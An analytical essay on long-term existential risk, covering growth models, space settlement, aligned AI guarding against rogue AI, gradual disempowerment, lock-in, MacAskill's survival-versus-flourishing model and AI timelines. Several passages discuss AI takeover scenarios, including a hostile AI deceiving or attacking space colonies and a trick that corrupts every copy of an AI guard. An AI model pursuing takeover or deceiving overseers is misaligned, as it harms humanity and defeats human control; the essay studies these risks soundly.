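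The new version answers Thorstad's objection about consumption but not his doubt about whether money can buy safety, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *b* is larger than *a*. If *b* isn't larger, people can't reduce the risk without becoming poorer, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. They also still assume that governments choose the best policy, and acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions.

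Rivalry is one likely cause of such a failure. In an online discussion of the original model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman pointed out that even rich countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Greater wealth therefore doesn't make a government more cautious when it expects to lose a war.

### Settling other planets

Sagan, like Parfit, thought that lasting survival depended on settling other planets. An asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. Even if settlement eliminated this risk along with those from nuclear war and climate change, his one-in-six estimate of total risk would shrink by just over 1 percent.

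Most of that total comes from misaligned AI and engineered disease, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI able to take over the Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Someone able to infect every person on Earth could probably put the germ on a spaceship. Settlements light-years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere, but such settlements are many centuries in the future. Ord argues that war, tyranny and disease are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another, and that misaligned AI would probably reach them all.

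As the number of settlements grows, most of the extinction risk soon comes from dangers they share. Suppose ten settlements each have a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten are destroyed is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the chance of extinction is about 1%, and adding more settlements could not reduce it below 1%.

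Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlers would leave the Earth to get away from everyone else. They might cut off all communication so that a hostile AI could not deceive them, and a few such colonies would be enough for a long future. A commenter answered that the AI could send a probe instead of a message, since a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall thought the AI would need odd motives to do this, and that defenders would have time to see an attack coming. The commenter replied that an AI that wanted every available resource would have as much reason to attack Pluto as to attack a remote island on Earth.

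Spreading across the galaxy might even increase the risk. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes technologies that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, such as self-replicating machines. If 100,000 independent settlements each had a one in a million chance per century of releasing such a technology, the risk to all of them would be about 10% a century. However, it is uncertain whether anything could destroy a galaxy, and monitoring settlers before they scatter would be one step towards preventing it.

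Shulman lists space among his reasons to expect safety, but only because it makes civilisation robust against local disruption. That seems right, since a colony on Mars could outlast a nuclear winter or an ordinary pandemic and help people on Earth rebuild. If humanity has already survived superintelligence, local disasters may also make up more of the remaining risk, in which case space settlement would reduce that risk by more than Ord's present figures suggest.

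### AI that guards against other dangers

The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces Shulman's September 2022 list of seven developments that could bring risk close to zero within a few centuries. Five of them are space settlement, wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters, cheap ways to detect and block dangerous germs, protection from nuclear winter for neutral countries, and local factories that could recover from the loss of global trade. The other two are aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI, and AI police that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

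The next few years would be decisive if aligned AI is what brings risk down. Superintelligent systems could develop the detectors, factories and spacecraft needed for safety in years instead of centuries, so building aligned AI would both end the greatest danger and begin the period of low risk. Thorstad set this idea aside. A note in the 2022 paper does mention Bostrom's version, in which AI places civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks.

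Shulman explained how aligned AI could keep misaligned AI in check. A rogue system today would have plenty of unused energy and material to multiply with. Once aligned systems had taken up those resources, there might be trillions of them for every human, and a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered. He guessed the remaining risk would be around one in a million per century, leaving aside strange possibilities such as our world being a simulation that gets shut down. A sceptical reader thought attacks by misaligned AI alone could still pose a 1 to 5% risk per century.

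Being outnumbered is a serious handicap for a rogue system if the guards fail independently. But if the guards are copies of one design, a trick that corrupts one may corrupt them all, in which case a trillion copies give little more protection than one. Shulman's low figure therefore holds only if the guards differ from one another or someone can find a shared flaw before an enemy does.

### One dominant system, several rivals, or a halt

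How well this protection works depends on how humanity survived. Suppose first that a single aligned system, or a government that controls it, becomes far stronger than any rival. It could stop anyone else from building dangerous AI or weapons, so most of the remaining danger would come from the system itself. Each replacement it designed would have to inherit its aims. If it replaced itself every year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting this wrong each time, the risk of losing alignment would be about 1% a century. Reducing that to 0.01% would require an error rate of one in a million per replacement. A superintelligence might manage this, since it could test its successors much more thoroughly than people can test AI now. But if a replacement did end up with the wrong aims, nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

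If several countries or companies have aligned systems of similar strength, each system will do what its owners want, and the owners may want to defeat one another. Shulman thinks they could sign binding treaties, enforced by AI systems that all parties had built or inspected together. This would help with the old arms control problem that neither side can be sure what the other is hiding. But the parties would still have to agree on the inspectors before one of them saw an advantage in attacking, and Shulman's point about the fear of conquest applies fully here. If the arrangement had a 10% chance of breaking down each century, and one breakdown in ten killed everyone, the risk would be 1% a century. That is much lower than Ord's estimate for this century, but it would still give humanity an expected future of about 10,000 years.

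In the remaining case, people survive because they halt AI development before anyone builds a superintelligence. This postpones the danger, but leaves no aligned AI to reduce the other risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if technology stops advancing while its existing dangers remain, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. They compare this to sending the world back to 1924 again and again, making people live through the twentieth-century nuclear standoffs each time.

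In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an earlier version of the 2024 paper objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, risk should drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The 2024 paper allows for this by separating the risk of having a technology from the risk of developing it. If all the danger comes from development, a complete halt is safest. But nuclear weapons would remain dangerous during a halt, so halting AI would hold off the danger from AI while leaving people exposed to others.

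Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now, and that aligned superintelligence would end all other risks. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 7% a century from everything except AI, so delaying superintelligence by 30 years would lower the chance of survival by about 2 percentage points.

| Choice | AI risk when development resumes | Chance of survival |
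|---|---|---|
| No halt | 10% | 90% |
| Halt for 30 years, no progress on safety | 10% | 88% |
| Halt for 30 years, some progress | 8% | 90% |
| Halt for 30 years, AI risk halved | 5% | 93% |

So a halt is worthwhile if researchers use the time to reduce the AI risk by more than a fifth. It also has to last, and if there is a 5% chance each year that some country or company breaks the agreement, the agreement has about a one in five chance of lasting 30 years.

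In the newest version of their growth paper, released in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that total risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero. That result concerns technology as a whole, but a halt could apply only to the most powerful AI systems and let vaccine research continue. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

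### What a narrow escape would suggest

Survival is evidence that later risk is lower than previously estimated. One of Thorstad's commenters compared humanity to a basketball team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than the forecasters thought, and they should expect it to keep winning. Similarly, a civilisation that has lasted eighty centuries probably did not face a 10% risk in each one.

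A narrow escape suggests that risk would not stay low. Companies that ignored warnings about AI, and governments that couldn't agree on limits, would probably handle the next dangerous technology just as badly. Another commenter argued that work to prevent extinction makes the most difference in scenarios where the danger is high, and that those may be the scenarios that remain dangerous afterwards.

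Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly coordinated, and nobody knows which.

| | Well coordinated | Badly coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI this decade | 2% | 18% |
| Later risk per century | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected future after survival | 100,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Risk removed by a project that cuts the AI risk by a tenth | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

On average, the AI risk is 10%, the project lowers it by one percentage point, and the expected future is 51,000 years. Multiplying the one-point reduction by 51,000 years gives an expected gain of 510 years of human survival. But 90% of the cases where the project saves humanity are in the badly coordinated world, where the future is short. Calculating the gain in each world separately and then averaging gives about 118 years, less than a quarter of the first answer.

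The size of this correction depends on how strongly the two risks are correlated, which nobody has measured. A close call could also make people more careful. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests. Some LEAP forecasters expected a smaller AI disaster to frighten governments in a similar way. If close calls reliably made people more careful, later risk could be lower in a world that barely survived than in one that never had a close call.

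### Losing influence after a safe start

Even AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask could leave humanity worse protected over time, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Even brutal regimes have depended on human cooperation, which has limited how badly they could treat everyone and for how long. If AI does all the work, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has much less reason to listen to its citizens.

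A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to a faster one that doesn't. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws protecting human workers. Parents and employers expect AI to take over, so they invest less in training people, who then fall further behind. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

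Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios always makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes rejected them. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to provoke movements, countermovements and perhaps major conflict before the technology arrives, with different countries taking different paths.

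Jedlička is probably right that people would not give up their influence quietly. Whether they succeeded in keeping it would depend largely on when they resisted. A general strike works while factories need workers, and a government can't easily suppress a revolt if its soldiers sympathise with the rebels. Both kinds of leverage disappear as machines take over the work and the fighting, so a movement that could change the outcome early on might achieve nothing twenty years later. Opposition could also lead to war between countries that restrict AI and countries that don't.

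The risk of people losing influence is probably greatest where several aligned AI systems compete, because any country that keeps people in charge risks falling behind. A single dominant system could slow this loss if its instructions included protecting human influence. If its instructions were only to prevent extinction, it could succeed while people lost their say in everything else.

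## Would the survivors' future be good?

Humanity could survive for millions of years and still have a future far worse than it might have been. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by William MacAskill, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that people may lose more in this way than through near-term catastrophe. MacAskill thinks work on the quality of the future is about as important as work on survival, but he isn't confident that it is more important.

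### Survival and flourishing as shares of the best future

The series treats the expected value of the future as *S* × *F* and compares the two factors. *S* is the chance of survival, and *F* is the quality of the future given survival, which MacAskill calls flourishing. Survival here means getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value. A permanent AI takeover counts as such a catastrophe, so *S* is lower than the chance that people merely stay alive.

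Solving the whole problem of survival would raise *S* to 100% and add (1 − *S*)*F*. Solving the whole problem of flourishing would raise *F* to 100% and add *S*(1 − *F*). The ratio of the flourishing gain to the survival gain is therefore

*S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*],

which is above 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. MacAskill's own views are close to an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%. On those figures, certain survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and perfect flourishing would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

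| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

Forethought points out that in the first row, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. *F* would have to reach 20% in the second row and 100% in the third, so the case for prioritizing flourishing over survival weakens quickly as catastrophe becomes more likely.

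Few estimates of the risk are high enough to remove the advantage. The AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. With an *S* of 75% and an *F* of 10%, the ratio is still 27. Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for the campaign group Pause AI, is much more pessimistic. In a written debate with MacAskill, which appears in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out life on Earth this century at about 90%, unless governments enforce a worldwide moratorium. That makes *S* about 10%, so the two problems are equally large even if MacAskill is right about *F*.

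The model also assigns no value to any future run by misaligned AI. Suppose such a future were worth 5% of the best feasible one, compared with 10% for humanity's. Raising *S* from 80% to 100% would then add only 1% of the best feasible future's value, instead of 2%. If an AI civilisation were as good as humanity's, a takeover would be no loss by this measure, even if the AI had killed everyone now alive. Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks that something besides the value of the long-run future matters.

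### Is the best future a small target?

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures come close to the best possible. It also argues that even a utopia of the usual kind, without war, poverty or disease, would miss almost all of what was possible, though most people would expect such a world to be much more than 10% as good as the best. The essay calls a near-best future a "eutopia", and rejects the "easy eutopia" view that society would reach one along many different paths without deliberately aiming for it.

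A single moral mistake could be enough. Imagine a rich, free society of 10 billion people who live excellent lives and own a trillion digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers and do most of the work. There could be that many because digital minds can live wherever there is energy, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth. Count each excellent life, human or digital, as 1, and suppose that in the best feasible future all these lives are excellent.

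| Average digital life | Value of the society, as a share of the best |
|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 100% |
| A tenth as good (0.1) | 11% |
| Neither good nor bad (0) | 1% |
| Very slightly bad (−0.01) | 0% |
| Bad (−0.1) | −9% |

The people in this society might never notice that anything was wrong. In every row of the table, they could vote, speak freely and live to 150. But the example works only if digital minds can be conscious and their welfare counts as much as a person's. If digital minds feel nothing, owning them does them no harm, and the society may be close to ideal.

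Mistreating digital minds is only one possible mistake. A society could also misjudge what makes a life go well, what it owes animals, how to use the resources in space, or how many people there should be. Suppose there are five such questions, and each wrong answer destroys 90% of the remaining value. If society has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and the answers are independent, *F* is 0.55^5, or about 5%. With a 90% chance on each question, *F* is about 62%.

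Whether the five answers are independent matters just as much. If the care and good judgement that lead a society to one right answer tend to lead it to the others, it might get either all five right or all five wrong. If those two outcomes are equally likely, *F* is about 50%, ten times as high as before. So a narrow target makes *F* low only if people are also likely to miss it.

### Would people find it and aim for it?

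In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the search for a near-best future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The island may be small, but the crew can reach it if they navigate well and want to go there. They can also send smaller boats to scout, and the expedition may succeed even if not everyone lands.

*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* lists ways humanity could fail to reach a very good future. Humanity might never work out what the best futures are, might be unable to work towards them, or might not care enough to try. The last of these is the hardest to dismiss. Superintelligent advisers could explain to the owners of digital minds exactly how much those minds suffer, and the owners could still prefer to keep the free labour. Many people today accept that factory farming causes great suffering and still buy its products. One participant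 in the comments Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread* warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

The series' third essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, acknowledges that people could get close to the best future by trading, even if they disagree about what it is. Suppose 99% of people want only a comfortable life on Earth, and 1% want to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds. The minority could offer the majority something they want on Earth in exchange for the right to settle those galaxies. Both groups would then get nearly everything they care about, so a small minority with the right values would be enough to bring about a future close to the best one.

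That bargain fails if the majority also want the galaxies, perhaps for prestige or as a military buffer. It also fails if one group holds all the power and has no need to bargain, or if some groups get their way through threats. The essay concludes that trade makes a near-best future more achievable but that the default outcome still falls far short of one. This worry seems reasonable, but whether *F* is 10% or 40% depends on how future people will bargain over resources nobody can yet reach, and there is very little evidence about that.

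### How early choices could become permanent

Improvements to society's values may not last. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen contrasted extinction, which is permanent, with changes to values and institutions, whose effects he expects later events to erase. Suppose a group wins a reform in 2030, and there is a 5% chance each decade that someone reverses it. The reform would last 200 years on average, which is 0.02% of a million-year future.

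If the reform also has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that chance adds an average of 10,000 years, about fifty times as long as the reform would otherwise last. Nearly all of the reform's long-run value therefore comes from the possibility of lock-in, in which an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes very hard to reverse.

Lock-in has been rare so far because rulers die, officials change sides and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. MacAskill described how AI could remove these limits. AI systems could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely, and a ruler might use AI to stay alive. An army of machines would obey orders to put down a revolt unless someone had built it to refuse. He also described how settling space could lead to lock-in. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it, and the rules in force during the first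 wave of settlement could decide who owns most of the reachable universe.

MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much and said a lot depends on what counts as lock-in. Neither gave a detailed argument for his comparison. MacAskill also expects most early choices to matter indirectly, by influencing later ones. A law that protects digital minds in 2028 might not last long, but it could change which rights a permanent settlement includes in 2040.

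If lock-in comes around 2030, work on the long-run future can't wait until after work on extinction. Suppose that in 2030 the United States and China sign a treaty that divides up the solar system, defines digital minds as property, and puts AI systems in charge of enforcing it forever. Nobody dies, and the risk of war may even fall. But researchers who had planned to work on the rights of digital minds after the danger of extinction had passed would be too late. A clause ending the treaty after thirty years would leave the question open, but someone would have to get it added before the signing.

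Lock-in could also be good. Existential security requires a system that keeps risk low for a very long time, and such a system could probably keep almost anything else in place too. People would then have to decide which other rules, if any, it should enforce.

Many people distrust anyone who wants to make that decision. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in the symposium, described attempts to change humanity's long-term course as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He said this description was cynical and oversimplified, but roughly his own view. Tremlett, who organised the debate, was also worried, because visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him now.

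MacAskill argues that nobody should commit to a particular vision of the future, because people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He would aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. In it, existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions after careful thought. This approach reduces the danger of locking in one group's mistakes, but someone would still need the power to stop those who would rather lock in their own values.

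### A large problem that may be hard to solve

The ratio of 36 doesn't account for how hard it is to improve flourishing, which is MacAskill's main doubt about his own case. Suppose a grant cuts the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%. If *F* is 10%, the grant adds 0.02% of the value of the best feasible future. A grant for flourishing would add the same amount by raising *F* from 10% to 10.025%.

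That looks like a very low bar, but nobody could tell whether a project had cleared it. For example, no observation in 2035 would show that a paper on space law will make the next million years slightly better. A researcher who tests AI systems for deception can at least check whether the tests catch a model deliberately trained to deceive.

MacAskill expects the lack of competition to make up for much of this difficulty. Based on the value the US government puts on a life, he reasons that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. They spend far less than that now, but he expects spending to rise as the dangers become obvious. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay to ensure that resources outside the solar system are put to their best use. Two participants doubted the trillion-dollar figure because officials use the value of a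 life to choose between small safety measures, and it may mean little when applied to a whole country.

MacAskill's claim also depends on what counts as work on flourishing. One commenter objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. If protecting democracy counts, millions of people already do such work. The claim fits better for narrow subjects that few people have studied, such as the ownership of space or the legal status of digital minds.

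MacAskill also compares work on flourishing with earlier work on AI takeover and engineered diseases. About a decade ago, that earlier work seemed hopeless to him, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Researchers then clarified the problems, machine learning advanced, and new organisations appeared that could use money and talent. He says he was wrong to be so sceptical and thinks work on flourishing could follow the same path. The comparison gives some reason to think people could find useful things to study. It is weaker evidence that the work would succeed, because nobody yet knows whether those organisations have made an AI takeover much less likely.

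A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* said that ideas about the world after AGI vary widely, but that Forethought seemed to have a very specific picture of it, including an explosion in AI's abilities and early competition for resources in space. Work designed for that picture may be useless if events go another way, but preventing extinction is useful in almost any future in which people would have good lives.

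### How much better than utopia could the future be?

Any figure for *F* also depends on a view about how value adds up. MacAskill defines quantities of value through gambles. On his definition, a future is 10% as good as the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

MacAskill tests this with a scenario he calls Common-sense Eutopia. A very large population lives extremely well, with complete scientific knowledge, no war, and an Earth restored to a natural paradise. People never leave the solar system, and their society ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this society achieves less than one part in 10^22 of the value that was possible. It would then be right to give it up for a gamble with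 a 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star and extinction otherwise. MacAskill said this conclusion "seems wild".

He also thinks it would be a problem to have to take a less extreme gamble, giving up a guaranteed Common-sense Eutopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth twice as much as the guaranteed outcome. But if value has an upper limit, and Common-sense Eutopia already reaches more than half of it, the gamble is worth less than a fifth as much.

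Mogensen replied that an upper limit need not make *F* high, since the limit could be enormously higher than anything people now expect. MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that anyone who accepts a limit does so from common sense, which suggests a fairly low one. In that case, survivors who built an ordinary utopia would have most of the available value. If *S* were 80% and *F* were 90%, survival would be the larger problem. MacAskill called the whole subject "a mess", and much of the ratio of 36 depends on a question in moral philosophy on which he has no settled view.

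Other views support work on flourishing without any estimate of *F*. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher at the symposium, thinks creating happy people doesn't benefit them, but that if people are going to exist, it matters that their lives go well. On this view, preventing extinction saves only the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could help far more people. MacAskill questioned whether improving the future would help those people, because almost anything people do now changes who is born later. St Jules answered that it can still be better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one, even if it isn't better for someone to exist than for nobody to exist.

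Mogensen argued against views of this kind. Each number below shows how well a person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same three people and the same total of 9, so D seems no worse than C. (Mogensen described D's total as higher, but his argument doesn't need that.) If B were better than A, D would have to be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, and on the view he is arguing against, that can't make an outcome better. So B isn't better than A either, even though B replaces a life not worth living with two good ones. Mogensen finds that absurd. St Jules granted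 that the example is compelling, but concluded instead that there may be no single ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

### Could later generations correct the mistakes?

A natural reply to MacAskill is that extinction is permanent, while survivors will have plenty of time to find and correct today's mistakes. People once accepted slavery almost everywhere, and later generations abolished it. Future generations can make similar corrections with better knowledge and perhaps with superintelligent help.

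The reply succeeds only if the future stays open and the people in it want to change. Suppose the chance of an early lock-in is 50%. If the future stays open, people correct enough mistakes to reach 60% of the best feasible value on average, but after a lock-in they reach only 10%. *F* is then 35%, and at an *S* of 80% the ratio falls from 36 to about 7. Under these assumptions, later generations' corrections remove most of MacAskill's advantage in scale, though not all of it.

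Keeping the future open is a more promising kind of work in this example, because each percentage point of extra probability that it stays open adds half a point to *F*, and nobody has to know what the best future looks like. Such work would include preventing a coup by a small group that controls the most capable AI, and refusing to let AI systems enforce any treaty that has no end date.

Survival leaves room to correct mistakes, but a society may not want to, and the worst mistakes are the least likely to be corrected. For example, the owners of a trillion digital minds could free them at any time, but the worse the owners' values were, the less likely they would be to do so.

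### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate of March 2025

The Effective Altruism Forum debated this choice in its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before the series appeared. Participants voted on whether extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They marked on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that reducing extinction risk should come first. MacAskill, John, St Jules, Mogensen and Colbourn answered questions in a symposium on the first day.

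Much of the argument depended on the meaning of "our". A footnote defined it as intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, so it would not count as extinction if superintelligence killed every human and built a flourishing civilisation of its own. MacAskill pointed out that under this definition most work on AI safety counts as improving the future, even when its purpose is to stop AI from killing everyone. Someone who cared most about human survival could therefore vote against prioritising the prevention of extinction.

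The definition also explains much of the spread in the participants' estimates. Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill guessed a 1 to 5% chance of passing the point of no return. Colbourn estimated 90%, partly because he doubted that the AI systems left behind would matter morally. Tremlett clarified during the week that a world with only unconscious AI should count as extinction, but many people had already voted by then, and one participant said he had ignored the footnote.

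The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image without figures, but many comments had the commenter's vote beside them. Of roughly 85 commenters with a visible vote, nearly two thirds disagreed with putting extinction first, and about a third agreed. This is weak evidence of overall opinion, because people who comment may differ from those who only vote, and at least one reader mixed up the two ends of the scale.

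Several people who favoured work on extinction accepted that improving the future might be more important but doubted that anyone could do it. One thought extinction was among the very few events whose effects would clearly last. Some on the other side thought too few people were working on how to reach a worthwhile future, and others feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness.

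Another commenter, jackva, thought the whole exercise was a mistake, because few projects predictably help with one goal and not the other, and because a public debate about trading extinction against other risks would alienate potential allies. The first point is largely right for AI. Research that keeps an AI system from deceiving its developers makes both extinction and an AI-assisted coup less likely. But a government that put one small, secretive agency in charge of all advanced AI, for example, might reduce the risk of an accident while making a permanent dictatorship more likely.

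### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than extinction, which has so far been the bottom of the scale, with a value of zero. A dictator might torture enemies for ever, a war between AI systems might involve deliberate cruelty, or an economy might run on digital minds in constant pain. Researchers call the chance of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. In MacAskill's model these futures lower *F* instead of *S*, because humanity or its successors survive in them. The *Better Futures* essays concentrate on making good futures better, but MacAskill accepts that preventing terrible ones might be the top priority, depending on someone's values and on what can be done.

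Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 95% chance of a future 20% as good as the best feasible one, and a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. The expected value of the future given survival, *F*, is then 0.95 × 20% − 0.05 × 100%, or 14%. If the chance of survival, *S*, is 80%, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.14% of the best feasible value. Lowering the chance of the terrible future from 5% to 4% instead adds 0.96%, nearly seven times as much.

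If the chance of the terrible future were above one in six, *F* would be negative, and raising *S* would make the expected future worse. At 25%, for example, *F* is −10%, so increasing the chance of survival from 80% to 90% lowers the expected value from −8% to −9%. The threshold depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets. For someone who thinks the terrible future is ten times as bad as the best one is good, the threshold is about 2%.

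There is no good estimate of that chance. John gives these risks low priority because he expects suffering to make up a very small part of what humanity's descendants do with their energy. He is less comfortable about the extremes, because the badness of a universe filled with as much suffering as possible seems to him much greater than the goodness of one filled with pleasure. Livestock are a reason for more concern. People don't farm animals to hurt them, but tens of billions a year live in conditions few people would defend, because those conditions make meat cheaper. Digital minds could suffer for the same reason. But a developer can redesign a digital worker in ways a farmer can't redesign a hen, and might find it easy to build one that enjoys its work.

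John Salter, a participant in the March debate, thought the far future looked bad on average and that reducing extinction risk only made that future more likely. Colbourn asked why he didn't then favour increasing the risk. Salter replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. MacAskill's series also leaves room for moral limits on how people pursue a better future. If *F* is negative, people could also work on making the terrible futures less likely, which would raise the value of survival.

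## Dividing effort when the date of powerful AI is uncertain

Someone deciding where to put money or work should multiply the probability of each possible date for powerful AI by how much the effort would reduce the risk if powerful AI arrived then. The best date to plan for may therefore not be the most likely one.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives before 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives later, and a research team can spend a year preparing for one case or the other. Preparing for the early case would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if AI arrives early, and preparing for the later case would cut it by 0.2 points if AI arrives later. The expected reduction in risk is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points from preparing for the early case and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points from preparing for the later one. With these figures the team should prepare for the later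 case, but different figures could favor the early one.

| Chance of arrival before 2030 | Cut in risk if early | Cut in risk if later | Value of preparing for early arrival | Value of preparing for later arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.10 | 0.09 |

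In the last row, early arrival deserves slightly more effort even though it has only a 10% chance.

This rule applies only to the next team's choice, not to the division of all effort, because the best projects for either case run out as more people take them up. If each doubling of effort on a case reduces risk by the same amount, the best split is proportional to the values in the last two columns. In the first row, a quarter of the effort would go to early arrival and three quarters to later arrival.

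Planning for a single date can mean ignoring most of the probability. Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by US presidential term, giving powerful AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord also warns governments against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

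### Early and late arrival as targets

If powerful AI arrives in 2027, governments and charities will have had little time to hire more researchers, so each person already working on the problem matters more. Those people also know which companies are likely to build powerful AI, roughly what methods the companies will use, and who will be in government. Researchers who prepare for 2027 first can still turn to later dates in 2028 if powerful AI hasn't arrived, but they can't prepare for 2035 first and then go back to 2027.

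If powerful AI arrives later, work to reduce the risk has more time to build on itself. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Students could finish their training, and candidates for minor political office could reach more powerful positions. But if many more people are working on the problem by 2035, each newcomer will matter less.

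In his 2014 essay on timing, Ord noted that money, political influence and supporters remain useful even if the danger takes an unexpected form, while research on a specific design might not. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or earns the subject enough academic respect to attract many more researchers.

If powerful AI arrives later, the world will also have changed more by then. Ord points out that the language models behind today's AI did not exist nine years ago. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. Detailed plans for regulating today's leading companies could be useless by then.

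Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so he reasons that the chance of it coming too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth, and that a book that would otherwise be much better than the alternatives is still worth writing. By the same reasoning, someone who gives powerful AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's November range, should value the book at no more than 35% of what it would otherwise be worth.

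Ord thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for powerful AI arriving early, while people who specialise in AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. Both could be true, for example if governments have no emergency plan and AI risk charities fund only two-year projects.

### An estimate of leverage

Forethought tried to estimate the value of preventing an AI takeover in three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each case, the value is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two researchers estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with poor values, and a failure to reflect or bargain well.

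| Value of the future without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

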